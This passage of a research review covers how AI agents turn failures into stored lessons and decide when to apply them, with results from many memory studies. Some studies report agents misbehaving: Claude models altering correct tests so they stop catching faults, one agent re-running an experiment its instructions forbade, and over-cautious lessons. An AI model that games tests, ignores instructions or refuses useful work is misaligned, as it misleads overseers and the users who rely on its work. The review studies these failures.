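|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 26.7% | 23.9 |
| **Plain similarity search** | 25.9% | 23.0 |
| **ReMem** | 40.7% | 21.8 |
| **MemRL** | 37.0% | 21.8 |
| **Reflexion** | 28.6% | 20.1 |
| **EvoTest** | 30.0% | 21.0 |
| **AutoSkill** | 46.2% | 17.6 |

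All six learning methods scored below the agent without memory, even though five of them avoided the old mistake more often. AutoSkill avoided it most often and had the lowest score. These agents noticed the analogy at least some of the time, but Huang and colleagues think they applied their experience of the old game too rigidly. For example, one reflection in the paper consists largely of directions, such as going west to the street and staying out of the restaurant, that would be useless or harmful in another game. The difference in scores mostly disappeared when the agents went through more episodes before the test.

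Agents seem more likely to avoid repeating an error when they have diagnosed the original failure correctly. For errors confined to a single step, such as ignoring an explicit warning, Huang and colleagues found that the model avoided the error 48.5% of the time when it had correctly noticed, located and explained the original failure, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Their figures imply a rate of about 21% when the model found the right step but explained it wrongly. This doesn't prove that good explanations prevent mistakes, because some mistakes may be easier both to explain and to avoid. Neither Qwen3-32B nor GPT-4.1, the other model tested, got all three parts of the diagnosis right for even 30% of the records.

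### Lessons that agents see and don't use

Both of those models date from 2025, but newer agents have similar trouble. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tracked whether an agent avoided 185 earlier mistakes on three later encounters with each. Written lessons nearly doubled the share it avoided all three times, but only to 18.9%.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine learning experiments. Its instructions said that training for 100 passes over the data makes a model overfit, meaning it learns the training examples too closely to do well on new ones, and that the agent should not test this setting again. The agent tested it at least six times over several runs, and the setting failed each time. It justified such repeats by saying that "this time the context is different". A court that distinguishes a precedent has to say what the difference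 is and why it matters, and this justification does neither. The paper also attributes the repeats to the agent's limited context window, which couldn't hold the full history of its experiments.

Agents may also keep a full record of a failure without extracting the lesson. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents played visual puzzles on a computer screen, where a few bad moves could make a level impossible to finish. When they tried again, 79% of the attempts ended in exactly the same dead end. Agents with the full history of the earlier attempt returned to that dead end at least as often as agents without the history. In all 24 summaries they wrote, the agents blamed problems such as a click that hadn't registered and didn't mention the actual cause, which was that the puzzle had run out of free holes.

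*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) gives a clearer example of a missed analogy. Its agents put away objects in a simulated home, and GPT-5.4-mini was given the whole history. If that history showed, for instance, that someone had corrected the agent's placement of a key chain and a credit card, each time to the same spot, the model might still not infer that a watch belonged there too. The analysis covered only failed episodes, so it doesn't show how often the model makes this mistake.

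### Do models see the parallel when both cases are in view?

An agent in the middle of a job has many other things to attend to. Tests of analogy are simpler because they can show the model both cases. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) points out that this removes the need for retrieval.

*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) summarises a dispute that followed early results. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 often matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, though it did worse on stories. Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 that such abilities were fragile. GPT-4 picked the analogous story 89% of the time when that story came first but 61% when it came second, while the order made no difference to people.

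Inani and colleagues then tested later models on 18 of the story problems that Gentner and colleagues had used with people, and varied the order. In one problem, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office because the principal raised his own salary and refused to raise hers. The model has to choose between two stories about a sailor who attacks his captain's cabin. In one story he attacks because the captain refused him a holiday, and in the other he attacks before the captain has announced anything. Llama-3.1-70B chose correctly 85.4% of the time and GPT-4o 82.3%, compared with 84.7% for people. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, their scores rose to 91.5% and 88.5%.

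Even older models could do as well as people when the choice depended on what caused what. But the stories have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. The two options also had the same characters, so surface similarity didn't favor either one much.

An analogy is harder to recognize when the wrong answer looks more like the original. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of stories based on proverbs. In one example, an overworked man keeps going and his boss rewards him. The analogous story is about a couple who come through hardship, while the wrong option is another story about work. With step-by-step reasoning, two small models (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) chose correctly 79% and 75% of the time when the right story resembled the original on the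 surface. When it didn't, they scored 42% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also had the models relabel each event in general terms, so that having too many projects became "tasks workload", then matched the labels by embedding. For stories that looked different, this raised the accuracy of embedding-based matching from 24% to 46% with Qwen and from 20% to 46% with Llama, but both results were still below chance.

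Models may also detect a parallel internally and still give the wrong answer. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three older models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ...", using only those for which the model knew both authors. When a model failed, its activations were less likely to contain the relation "author of". Replacing the first pair with one from a question the model had answered correctly fixed up to 38% of the errors.

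Lee and colleagues tried to correct the remaining errors by copying the activations for "Jane Austen" to the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the question. This fixed up to 38% of them. In those cases the model had apparently identified the relation but not applied it to the new pair. The figure comes from the combination of layers that worked best, so it somewhat overstates the effect. People mostly struggle to notice a relation, and can usually apply it once they do.

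Lee and colleagues then gave related models a story, a true analogy to it, and a misleading story that used similar words. Simple classifiers could tell the true analogy from the misleading story about 83% of the time using activations from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B. But when the model chose the wrong story, its representation of the original was closer to the misleading story than to the true analogy in most layers.

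## How should a lesson be drawn from a failure and written down?

An agent can miss an analogy because of how it worded the lesson in the first place. The shop's agent has one loss to learn from, and that loss supports all of these lessons:

| Lesson | Photos with no copy | Throwaway test database |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy the name column before deleting it** | Misses the danger | Causes no needless backup |
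| **Back up before migrating** | Misses the danger | Causes a needless backup |
| **Before destroying data that people need, make sure someone can restore it** | Calls for a copy | Causes no needless backup |
| **Be careful with actions that cannot be undone** | Suggests caution but no action | May cause needless caution |

Judges face the same choice when they decide how generally to read a ruling. The third lesson works best here, but it is harder to use. An agent can easily recognise a migration, but it has to find out whether people need the data and whether anyone can restore it. The agent also had little reason to prefer the third lesson when it wrote its note, because it hadn't yet seen the photos or the test database.

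### Learning only from failures

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested how much agents learn from failures alone. For each model, they collected tasks it had failed in all three attempts. The agent worked through these tasks in order and drew lessons only from the runs that failed, without being told that they had failed. The study covered ten models in four environments (household chores, customer service, online shopping and websites). It used three systems: ReasoningBank; SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions; and Evo-Harness, which maintains general and topic-specific guidance.

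The lessons helped agents repair some old failures but rarely helped with new tasks. On the websites, agents that retried a task just after learning from it succeeded 3.5% to 15.4% of the time. On tasks they had never seen, most did no better after learning than before. For example, Qwen3.5-35B repaired 11.1% of its old failures on a discussion forum, but its success on new forum tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. That drop is only two tasks out of 27, but the pattern recurred across models and systems and held in a longer run of 800 household chores. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, whose shopping score rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

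Three annotators then traced a sample of lessons back to the runs they came from. They found four kinds of error, and a single update to an agent's lessons could contain several. The ranges cover eleven combinations of model, system and environment:

| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Praising what caused the failure** | An agent used 20 of its 30 steps to search drawers, then recorded exhaustive search as a good strategy | 20–44% |
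| **Blaming the wrong cause** | An agent on the wrong shopping page took the page's filters as proof that it was in the right category | 25–53% |
| **Losing conditions or adding certainty** | "Go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page" | 20–35% |
| **Giving harmful instructions** | An agent advised giving up on a customer's problem after three failed explanations, though it could still have tried repairs | 23–43% |

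The condition lost in the third row matters because, without it, an agent will go back even from a page that shows the right product. The agents probably praised some bad strategies because they didn't know they had failed. Stronger models made fewer errors but still made many. With Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower error rate than Qwen3.5-27B in ten of twelve comparisons, but its rates ranged from 20% to 39%.

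A lesson can be correct and still not help with new tasks. Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct, and tested them in five combinations of model, system and environment. In all five, the agents repaired modestly more old failures. On new tasks, however, four of the five did no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were still tied to particular steps of the original task. Similarly, "Copy the name column before deleting it" is correct but doesn't help with the photos.

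Lessons from successful runs improved Qwen3.5-27B's results on new tasks more than lessons from failures did. This makes sense, because a successful run demonstrates a whole procedure that works. Giving the agent the official verdict on each failed run, or letting it go back and explore what went wrong, helped only a little. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair to failures, because the successful runs came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, so the two sets of lessons also came from very different tasks.

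*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* found the opposite on two benchmarks, ScienceWorld and a crafting game based on Minecraft. Lessons from failed runs alone led to better results than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. The model knew which runs had failed, and all the runs came from the same set of training tasks. Failures may therefore be more useful when an agent knows it has failed and its tasks aren't all far beyond its ability.

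### How a note becomes broader than the experience

Models can also leave conditions out of their notes when nothing has gone wrong. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the model then wrote a note for later sessions. In one note, the model wrote that the user didn't want to confirm actions such as deletions, but didn't mention how minor the chore had been. On a five-level scale of how much a permission covers, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

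A second experiment compared such notes with full records of the same sessions. The models first repaired outdated tests of correct code, then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 0.8% of runs with the full record and 3.2% with no memory.

The record presumably helped because it still contained the reason for changing the test, which was that the code had been correct. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault in 11.0% of runs without memory and 44.7% with the full record, so a model can overgeneralise from a complete account too. In the confirmation experiments, how broad a note looked didn't reliably predict how much harm it did, so checking a lesson's wording is no substitute for testing what an agent does with it.

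### Rewriting lessons again and again

Many agents revise their notes whenever they gain experience, and each revision may drop a condition on when a lesson applies. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. It then revised its notes after each puzzle, using the correct solution. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had dropped to 52.6%. When it instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so bad luck and bad evidence can't explain the drop.

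The paper describes three things that go wrong:

- **The model groups unlike episodes together.** When it had to summarise after every batch, it often combined different types of puzzle into one lesson.
- **Conditions drop out.** This probably happened to the note that recommended a heat source even for freezing.
- **The notes fit the examples too closely.** After many puzzles of one kind, the model could still solve exact repeats but did badly on simple variations.

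Another experiment changed what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| How the model kept its experience | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| **Rewrote its old notes** | 43.2% |
| **Only added notes, with the old ones in view** | 50.0% |
| **Added and deleted notes, but never edited them** | 64.0% |
| **Only added notes, without seeing the old ones** | 70.0% |
| **Kept the full episodes and wrote no notes** | 76.6% |

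Forbidding edits gained about 21 points when the model could still delete notes. Hiding the old notes gained 20 points when the model could only add notes, which suggests that early mistakes influenced later notes. For the shop's agent, the safest policy is to write a separate note about each loss and leave the old notes alone.

Full episodes did best, but they included correct solutions that the model could imitate, and the record of the lost names contains none. Full records also pile up, so according to the paper, an agent will eventually need some form of summary.

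Summarising several failures together can work if the failures are related. In *Mistake Notebook Learning*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw each lesson from a cluster of failures and update the agent's notes only if its performance on the batch improves. Their method was competitive with other memory methods on mathematics, database queries and interactive tasks.

### Detailed or general?

The case for full records is weaker when the new task is of a different kind. Kim and colleagues found that general insights worked better than full records across coding benchmarks. Among the insights, the most general 30% led to an average score of 0.534, slightly higher than the 0.523 for the most specific 30%.

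These results conflict less than they seem to. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes between repeating an old task, solving a new variant of it, and applying the same structure to a different task. The puzzle experiments tested repeats and variants, where details remain useful, while Kim and colleagues tested transfer to different tasks, where most details are a distraction.

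*Learning How to Remember* (2026) builds this idea into an agent, which receives detailed memories for very similar tasks and abstract ones for less similar tasks. On the photo job, the shop's agent would get the general warning about destroying data, which is what it needs. But the throwaway test database looks almost identical to the live one, so the agent would get the detailed backup procedure, which it shouldn't follow there.

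An agent can also keep both abstract summaries and the original details, and move between them. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Hippocam, an agent whose summaries become more abstract as they age but which can still recover the original messages. Using only its memory of household chores, Hippocam averaged 78.9% progress on science tasks, while the best of six other systems averaged 62.7%. Hippocam differs from those systems in many ways, so its higher score may not come from being able to recover the details.

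### Linking a lesson to its evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* offers a more direct test of this idea with a system called WikiTrace. WikiTrace stores each experience in three linked layers:

1. **An insight,** which states what to do, when it applies, and whether the original run succeeded.
2. **A diagnosis** of why the run succeeded or failed.
3. **The raw record** of the run.

The system writes these once and never edits them. At the start of a new task, the agent sees every insight. It has instructions to open the source if an insight lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or contradicts another insight, and to look again whenever an action fails.

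In one household example, an agent using a different memory system had a rule that a task involving a lamp was finished once the object sat beside the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed a task that it could solve without memory. The run that the rule was drawn from contradicted it, but the agent had no way to look at that run.

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the insights alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The links also reduced the harm from memory. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the insights alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. It failed 9.7% of the time when the researchers reran it without memory, so some of these failures are due to chance. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than the insights alone.

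The links helped most when the agent looked for a specific fact because an attempt had been blocked. In those cases, it scored 17.3 points higher than the agent that had only the insights. When it opened a source as a routine check, it scored 3.4 points higher.

Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions rather than the evidence. Only the WikiTrace agent's prompt included instructions to check its lessons, and that agent did better than the other even in runs where it opened none of the evidence. In those runs it also reported using 19% to 28% fewer insights, perhaps because the prompt had made it more selective. Giving both agents the same instructions to check their lessons would help separate the two effects.

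During the photo job, the shop's agent could follow a link from "back up before migrating" to the log of the failed migration and learn that databases had little to do with the loss. But it will open the log only if it has already been shown the lesson and the lesson seems worth checking. WikiTrace avoids this problem by showing the agent every insight, which becomes impractical as the collection grows.

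### Triggers the agent can observe

A lesson is easier to remember in time if it includes a sign that the agent can see before it acts, as CHEF's index of ingredients did. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gives each lesson a title, advice, supporting evidence, a confidence level and an "applicability" field. That field names a phase of the work and an observable trigger, such as "error recovery: user provides authentication for authorized action". The agent sees all its lessons and is told to use one when it can observe the trigger.

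The paper tested this system with GPT-5.5 on 720 requests that each required several tools, which the agent had to find by searching. It separated lessons about what to avoid or improve from lessons about what to repeat, and a single run could produce both:

| Lessons from | Right tools found | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 75.2% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| **Failures** | 81.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
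| **Successes** | 78.7% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| **Both** | 81.1% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures mainly helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it finish sooner. The differences in correct answers between the three kinds of memory could be due to chance. Every lesson had a trigger, so the experiment can't show whether triggers had any effect.

One of the paper's own lessons shows how an observable trigger can mislead. The lesson applies when a tool reports that a file operation succeeded, and it advises the agent to trust that report unless there is some sign of a problem. This saved the agent from pointless checks in the benchmark, but in the shop it would have given the agent a reason not to check after the migration.

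A better trigger for the shop's lesson is "before running a command that deletes or replaces stored content". It fits both the photos and the migration, but also the test database, so the agent still has to check the lesson's other conditions. An agent can add to these conditions later. For example, *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) derives "use when" and "avoid when" conditions from how a memory performs in use.

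### What the record should contain

A near case, which resembles the original but where the lesson doesn't hold, can show that a lesson is too broad. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, use such cases to decide whether to store a lesson. Their system writes each lesson as a hypothesis with a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check the result. It then tries the lesson temporarily on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to show it is too broad, and 16 that the agent can already solve. If the lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows the precondition once and tests it again.

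In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on their intended tasks, because they caused too much trouble elsewhere. On average, these 101 lessons failed 22.8% of the tests for excessive breadth. When Tang and colleagues removed these tests, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 37.4% without the tests, to 37.1% without the narrowing step, and to 35.6% without the structured format. The paper's figures for rival systems are hard to trace to their sources, so these comparisons within one system are more informative than the paper's rankings.

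The shop's lesson could then have four parts, which have different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Part | Entry for the lost names | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The script deleted the only copy of data that people needed | Only indirectly: in BenchTrace, agents that diagnosed a failure correctly were less likely to repeat it |
| **Conditions** | Before deleting or replacing stored content, check whether people need it and whether anyone can restore it. If they need it and nobody can, make a copy and test it | Partly: narrowing the precondition helped Tang and colleagues' agent, but triggers have no separate test |
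| **Evidence** | A link to the log, including any facts that made the migration look safe | Yes, in WikiTrace, though its agent also had instructions to check |
| **Near case** | A test database that a script rebuilds from scratch needs no backup, but check the connection first | Only as a way to screen lessons, not as text for the agent to read |

A single failure doesn't supply the near case, so the agent has to construct one. It can change one fact about the failure at a time and consider whether the names would still have been lost. They would still have vanished if the script had run at noon, but the shop could have restored them if someone had made a working copy that morning. These answers are guesses, and they depend on the same diagnosis as the lesson. The agent can check some of them by creating a scratch database with invented names, running the old script on it at noon, and trying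 to restore the column from a copy.

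## How should an agent decide, at the moment of use, whether to follow a lesson?

The shop's agent can learn more about why the real names vanished by running the old script on invented names. But it still has to decide how to handle today's job, usually without being certain that the lesson applies.

How sure it needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the lesson applies. Let C be the cost of following it when it doesn't apply (a false analogy), and L the cost of ignoring it when it does (a missed analogy). Both costs count only what the agent loses compared with making the right choice. Following the lesson then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pL. The agent should follow the lesson when

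(1 − p)C < pL, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a backup takes ten minutes, and without one the agent could destroy 2,000 minutes of someone's work. If the lesson applies, skipping the backup saves ten minutes but loses 2,000, so L is 1,990. The threshold is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, so the agent should make the backup unless it is more than 99.5% sure that it doesn't need one.

Other precautions have larger downsides. After a pricing mistake, the agent noted that it should consult the owner before a large price change (the owner didn't order this). Today she is on a long flight. If the change doesn't need her judgment, waiting for her would set the shop back by the equivalent of 200 minutes of work. If it does, going ahead would set the shop back by 300 minutes more than waiting. The agent should therefore wait only if p, the probability that the change needs her judgment, is above 200/(200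 + 300), or 40%. If p is 25%, the expected loss is 150 minutes from waiting unnecessarily (75% of 200) and 75 minutes from going ahead when she was needed (25% of 300), so the agent should go ahead.

An agent that follows a lesson whenever the lesson is more likely than not to apply uses a 50% threshold for both decisions. That threshold is roughly right for the price change but a hundred times too high for the backup.

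The agent often doesn't need a precise estimate of p. Any value from 1% to 100% leads to the same decision about the backup. The decision is harder when p is near the threshold, because the agent would need to see hundreds of similar jobs to tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 1%.

### When a check is worth its price

The agent can also check whether the lesson applies before it decides. Without a check, it picks the option with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)C. A perfect check would prevent both mistakes, so it is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than that loss.

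For the price change, with p at 25%, the agent should spend up to 75 minutes finding out whether the owner's judgment matters. This limit is highest, at 120 minutes, when p is exactly at the threshold. For the backup, the limit is about ten minutes, because the agent can always make the backup instead.

Suppose the agent believes it is using the throwaway test database, but there is a 0.1% chance that it has connected to the live one by mistake. That chance is below the threshold, so a ten-minute backup isn't worthwhile. But ignoring the risk has an expected loss of about two minutes, so the agent should spend ten seconds checking the connection.

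Real checks can give wrong answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, studied this problem for stored facts. In their example, an agent has a shipping address that it saved sixty days ago. To put invented numbers on it, suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, and declining to ship costs $10. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The best policy depends on how much the shop would lose if the parcel went to the wrong place:

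- **Below about $31:** ship without checking.
- **Between $31 and $720:** check, and ship only if the check confirms the address.
- **Above $720:** decline without checking.

In the last case, the check is worth nothing because the agent would decline whatever it showed. Even after a confirmation, there is a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong. For a $1,000 parcel, that is an expected loss of $12, which is more than the cost of declining.

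Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard on this reasoning. When an agent proposes an action with lasting effects, the gate identifies the stored facts that the action depends on and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. It runs the check with the highest expected net benefit, updates its estimates, and repeats until no check is worth running. It then allows the action, declines it or sends it back for a new plan. When the researchers kept the evidence the same and varied only the possible loss, the gate ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

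In one set of simulated assistant tasks, two thirds of the proposed actions would have done harm. The AMV-Guard gate let through all the safe actions and none of the harmful ones. It did a third less checking than a static version of the same gate. Harm still occurred in 7% of all runs, because some agents had misunderstood the request or planned badly from the start.

### How sensible precautions add up

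Suppose the shop's agent has 30 lessons about migrations. Each calls for a different ten-minute precaution against a different way to lose the same 2,000 minutes of work, and each has a 1% chance of applying, which is twice the threshold. An agent that considers the lessons one at a time will follow all 30 and spend five hours preparing for a job that may take ten minutes.

The mistake is using the same L for every precaution. Once the agent has made and tested a backup, a further accident would take perhaps 30 minutes to put right instead of 2,000. The next precaution would then save 1% of 30 minutes, or 18 seconds, but still take ten minutes. The agent should therefore start with the precaution that covers the most dangers and recalculate L before considering another.

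Sometimes each precaution guards against a different risk and is worth the effort. If together they take more effort than the job is worth, the agent should drop the job or find a safer way to do it. It won't notice this if it only considers lessons one at a time.

Wang and colleagues' second experiment shows how much too many checks can cost. It used 100 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, each with accurate and with outdated memories:

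| | Tasks completed | Runs with a harmful action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never check** | 35.5% | 19.5% | 0 |
| **Check everything** | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.60 |
| **Static gate** | 30.5% | 10.5% | 2.66 |
| **AMV-Guard** | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.09 |

The agent that checked everything went ahead with only 55% of the safe actions. It avoided slightly more harm than AMV-Guard but completed fewer than half as many tasks. AMV-Guard did no better here than the static gate, except that it cost less.

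A single lesson can also make an agent too cautious. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of machine learning tasks, each with a time limit. On one task, Claude Opus 5 began with a large experiment, ran out of time and submitted nothing. The lesson it drew was to produce a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning, and to limit its later experiments. On a later task it submitted something early but made only two valid attempts and scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect. A fresh copy of the agent, without the lesson, made eight valid attempts and scored 0.998. The early submission was sensible and did little harm. Exploring so little afterwards probably hurt the agent more, though this is one case that the researchers picked as an illustration.

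### Was the rule bad, or the use?

When a lesson does harm, the agent can change the lesson or change when it uses it. DiscernMem, the system in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tries to work out which by rerunning tasks. It is designed for teams of agents in which each role, such as a critic, has its own lessons. Every lesson has "use when" and "avoid when" conditions. After the team finishes a task, DiscernMem does the following:

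1. **Replay the task.** The team repeats the task once with only the lesson in question and once with no lessons, under the same settings. The difference in score is the lesson's effect.
2. **Check the use.** If the lesson lowered the score, a language model compares its conditions with what the role could see before it acted. If they don't match, the model blames the use.
3. **Look for a defect.** If the conditions do match, the model compares the two runs and looks for a specific fault in the rule, such as a missing step. If it finds none, it leaves the rule alone.
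4. **Respond.** After a wrong use, the system adds an "avoid when" condition, if the model can name one. After a defect, the model proposes edits. The system accepts an edit only if the team does at least as well with it as with the old rule or with no lesson, on the current task and up to three earlier ones.

Successes matter too. If a lesson helps on at least two tasks, the model can add a broader "use when" condition.

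In one case, an agent had a rule to drop a ball at its target only if it was carrying the ball and the target was "reachable and valid". The agent had no way to observe whether a target was valid, so it kept picking up and dropping the same ball. Its score fell from 0.75 without the rule to 0.50 with it. DiscernMem deleted the "reachable and valid" condition, and the score recovered.

In another case, a critic had learned to keep only the directly credited director when a film lists several. The system then retrieved this rule for a question about who composed the music for *Step Across the Border*. The critic rejected the correct answer, Fred Frith, because it treated the question as one about directors. DiscernMem left the rule unchanged, and the rule helped with later questions within its scope.

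Adding an "avoid when" condition is like a court distinguishing a precedent, and rewriting the rule is like overruling it. Unlike a court, DiscernMem can rerun old cases to check whether a new rule would make their results worse, but it does this only for edits and adds exceptions without testing them. Exceptions accumulate and always take priority, so if the model writes one too broadly, later successes can't remove it. And if the model mistakes a bad rule for a good one used in the wrong situation, the rule stays in the store with a growing list of exceptions.

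DiscernMem was tested with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of factual questions, a coding test and a planning test. It had the highest average score on all three team designs, beating the best rival by 0.7, 0.5 and 4.3 points. The paper also reports gains of 11 to 17 points over teams without memory, but those baseline scores come from an earlier paper. In the DiscernMem paper's own runs without lessons, one team scored 26.43 on planning and 80.75 on coding, far above the earlier paper's 16.39 and 68.40. With DiscernMem, that team scored 29.15 and 81.60, so the lessons added roughly three points on planning and one on coding.

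The ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, looked at planning with one team design and coding with another:

| | Planning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 29.15 | 81.35 |
| **Without role and condition information** | 27.40 | 80.20 |
| **Without testing edits** | 26.31 | 79.50 |
| **Without either** | 25.36 | 78.80 |

Testing the edits mattered more than the conditions did. On planning, the version that accepted edits without testing them did no better than a team with no lessons. But these are single runs, and the planning test has only 60 problems.

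All this rerunning takes a lot of compute. Judging two lessons after one task takes three extra runs, and testing repairs to one faulty rule can take up to 36, not counting the runs with the old rule and with no rule. Falsification tests like those of Tang and colleagues take 80 runs per candidate lesson, because the agent attempts each of 40 test tasks with and without the lesson. Replay also requires a task that the agent can safely repeat and score automatically. The shop's agent could replay its migration if it had a copy of the database.

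Replay takes fewer resources if it repeats a single decision and stops before acting. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Anchor, a system in which the model picks out important decisions from a finished task, labels each as good or bad, and writes a lesson about it. Anchor then shows the model the same situation with and without the lesson and compares the probabilities the model gives each action. It stores the lesson only if the lesson shifts probability far enough towards a good action or away from a bad one.

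In the simulated household ALFWorld, an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B completed 61.2% of tasks without memory and 73.4% when it stored every lesson. Storing only lessons that caused a large shift in its choice of action raised this to just 74.9%. Also requiring the shift to be in the right direction raised it to 96.3%, with 41% fewer lessons than when it stored them all. A lesson that strongly influences an agent may well be influencing it in the wrong direction. The test is coarse because in ALFWorld it compares only the first piece of text in each action, usually the verb, so it can't distinguish a lesson that sends a dirty plate to the sink from one that sends it to the bin. It also tests each lesson in the situation it came from, so it doesn't establish whether the lesson fits the next one.

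### Answering first and consulting the lesson afterwards

A lesson in the prompt can influence an agent even if the agent would have rejected it on reflection. Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, avoids this by having the agent answer a question before any lesson can intervene. A lesson may then propose a change to the answer, which has to pass four checks:

- **Kind of memory.** A lesson about tracking changes over time may suit records of conversations but not a novel.
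- **Kind of answer.** A preference for short answers helps with "where" questions but can cut the explanation out of an answer to a "why" question.
- **Evidence.** The change must stay within what the agent found. It can't introduce a year that no source supports, for example.
- **Track record.** Lessons of the same type must have improved answers in other conversations.

If no proposed change passes, the system abstains and keeps the original answer.

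CAVE-Mem abstains most of the time. On 300 questions about long stories, it changed 16 answers and raised the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 38.7 to 39.4 out of 100. On questions about long conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, it scored 60.4 against 54.5 for the best rival. Its gate doesn't explain every lead, since on one set of 128 questions CAVE-Mem changed no answers but still scored two points higher than the best rival.

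In Li's ablation, the biggest early gain came from making answers fit the question, because many of the original errors were answers that didn't. The evidence checks then blocked changes whose conditions didn't hold. More abstention isn't always better, since very strict thresholds blocked useful corrections, although loose ones let through erratic changes. The components build on one another, so it's hard to tell how much abstention contributes by itself.

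The shop's agent has to consult its lessons before it overwrites the photos, but it could draft a plan first and then consider whether a lesson should change it. It shouldn't abstain when in doubt, as CAVE-Mem does. Abstaining amounts to setting a high threshold for p, which is reasonable when wrongly changing an answer does about as much harm as missing a correction. The shop's threshold is 0.5%, so its agent should make the backup even when it is unsure whether the lesson applies.

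### Adapting a memory to the current task

A memory can also be relevant but unusable as it stands. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* describes an agent in ALFWorld whose records of past successes used an older set of commands. With Qwen2.5-14B as the model, the agent completed 72.4% of tasks without the records and only 20.1% with them. Shortening the records hardly helped. Rewriting the outdated commands, which appeared in just 19 of 877 lines, raised the completion rate to 82.1%.

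Their system, MATE, does this rewriting after retrieval, by looking up each old command in a fixed table. It also removes old instructions and shortens the records to about a tenth of their length. With MATE, the same model completed 81.3% of tasks, and a larger model completed 93.3%, compared with 87.3% without memory. MATE needs no extra runs or calls to a language model.

MATE helps only when past records use commands that differ from the current ones. When the records already used the current commands, full records did slightly better than adapted ones (79.9% against 76.9%). On travel planning, full records led by up to five points. A fixed table also can't adapt a record of backing up a database to the task of copying photos, unless someone has already included photos in the table.

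### Can the model be trusted to judge?

Most of these methods rely on a language model to judge whether a lesson applies, often the same model whose mistakes the lessons are meant to prevent. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, an agent kept repeating a failed experiment, judging each time that the context was different. Asking it again whether its lesson applied would probably have produced the same judgment.

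A model can also approve its own mistakes when it writes a lesson. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and try again. People reviewed a sample of customer service lessons and found that 22% of those written through self-reflection alone preserved an error in this way.

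Other models can help catch such errors. Zhu and colleagues had two different models attempt each task, a third write lessons from the attempts, and the first two vote on every lesson. Requiring both votes reduced the share of lessons that preserved an error to 5%, compared with 11% for a method in which one model compared four of its own attempts. On a fixed set of candidate lessons, the vote rejected 88% of the incorrect ones but also 18% of the correct ones. Different models can still miss the same error, and voting adds no new facts about the current job.

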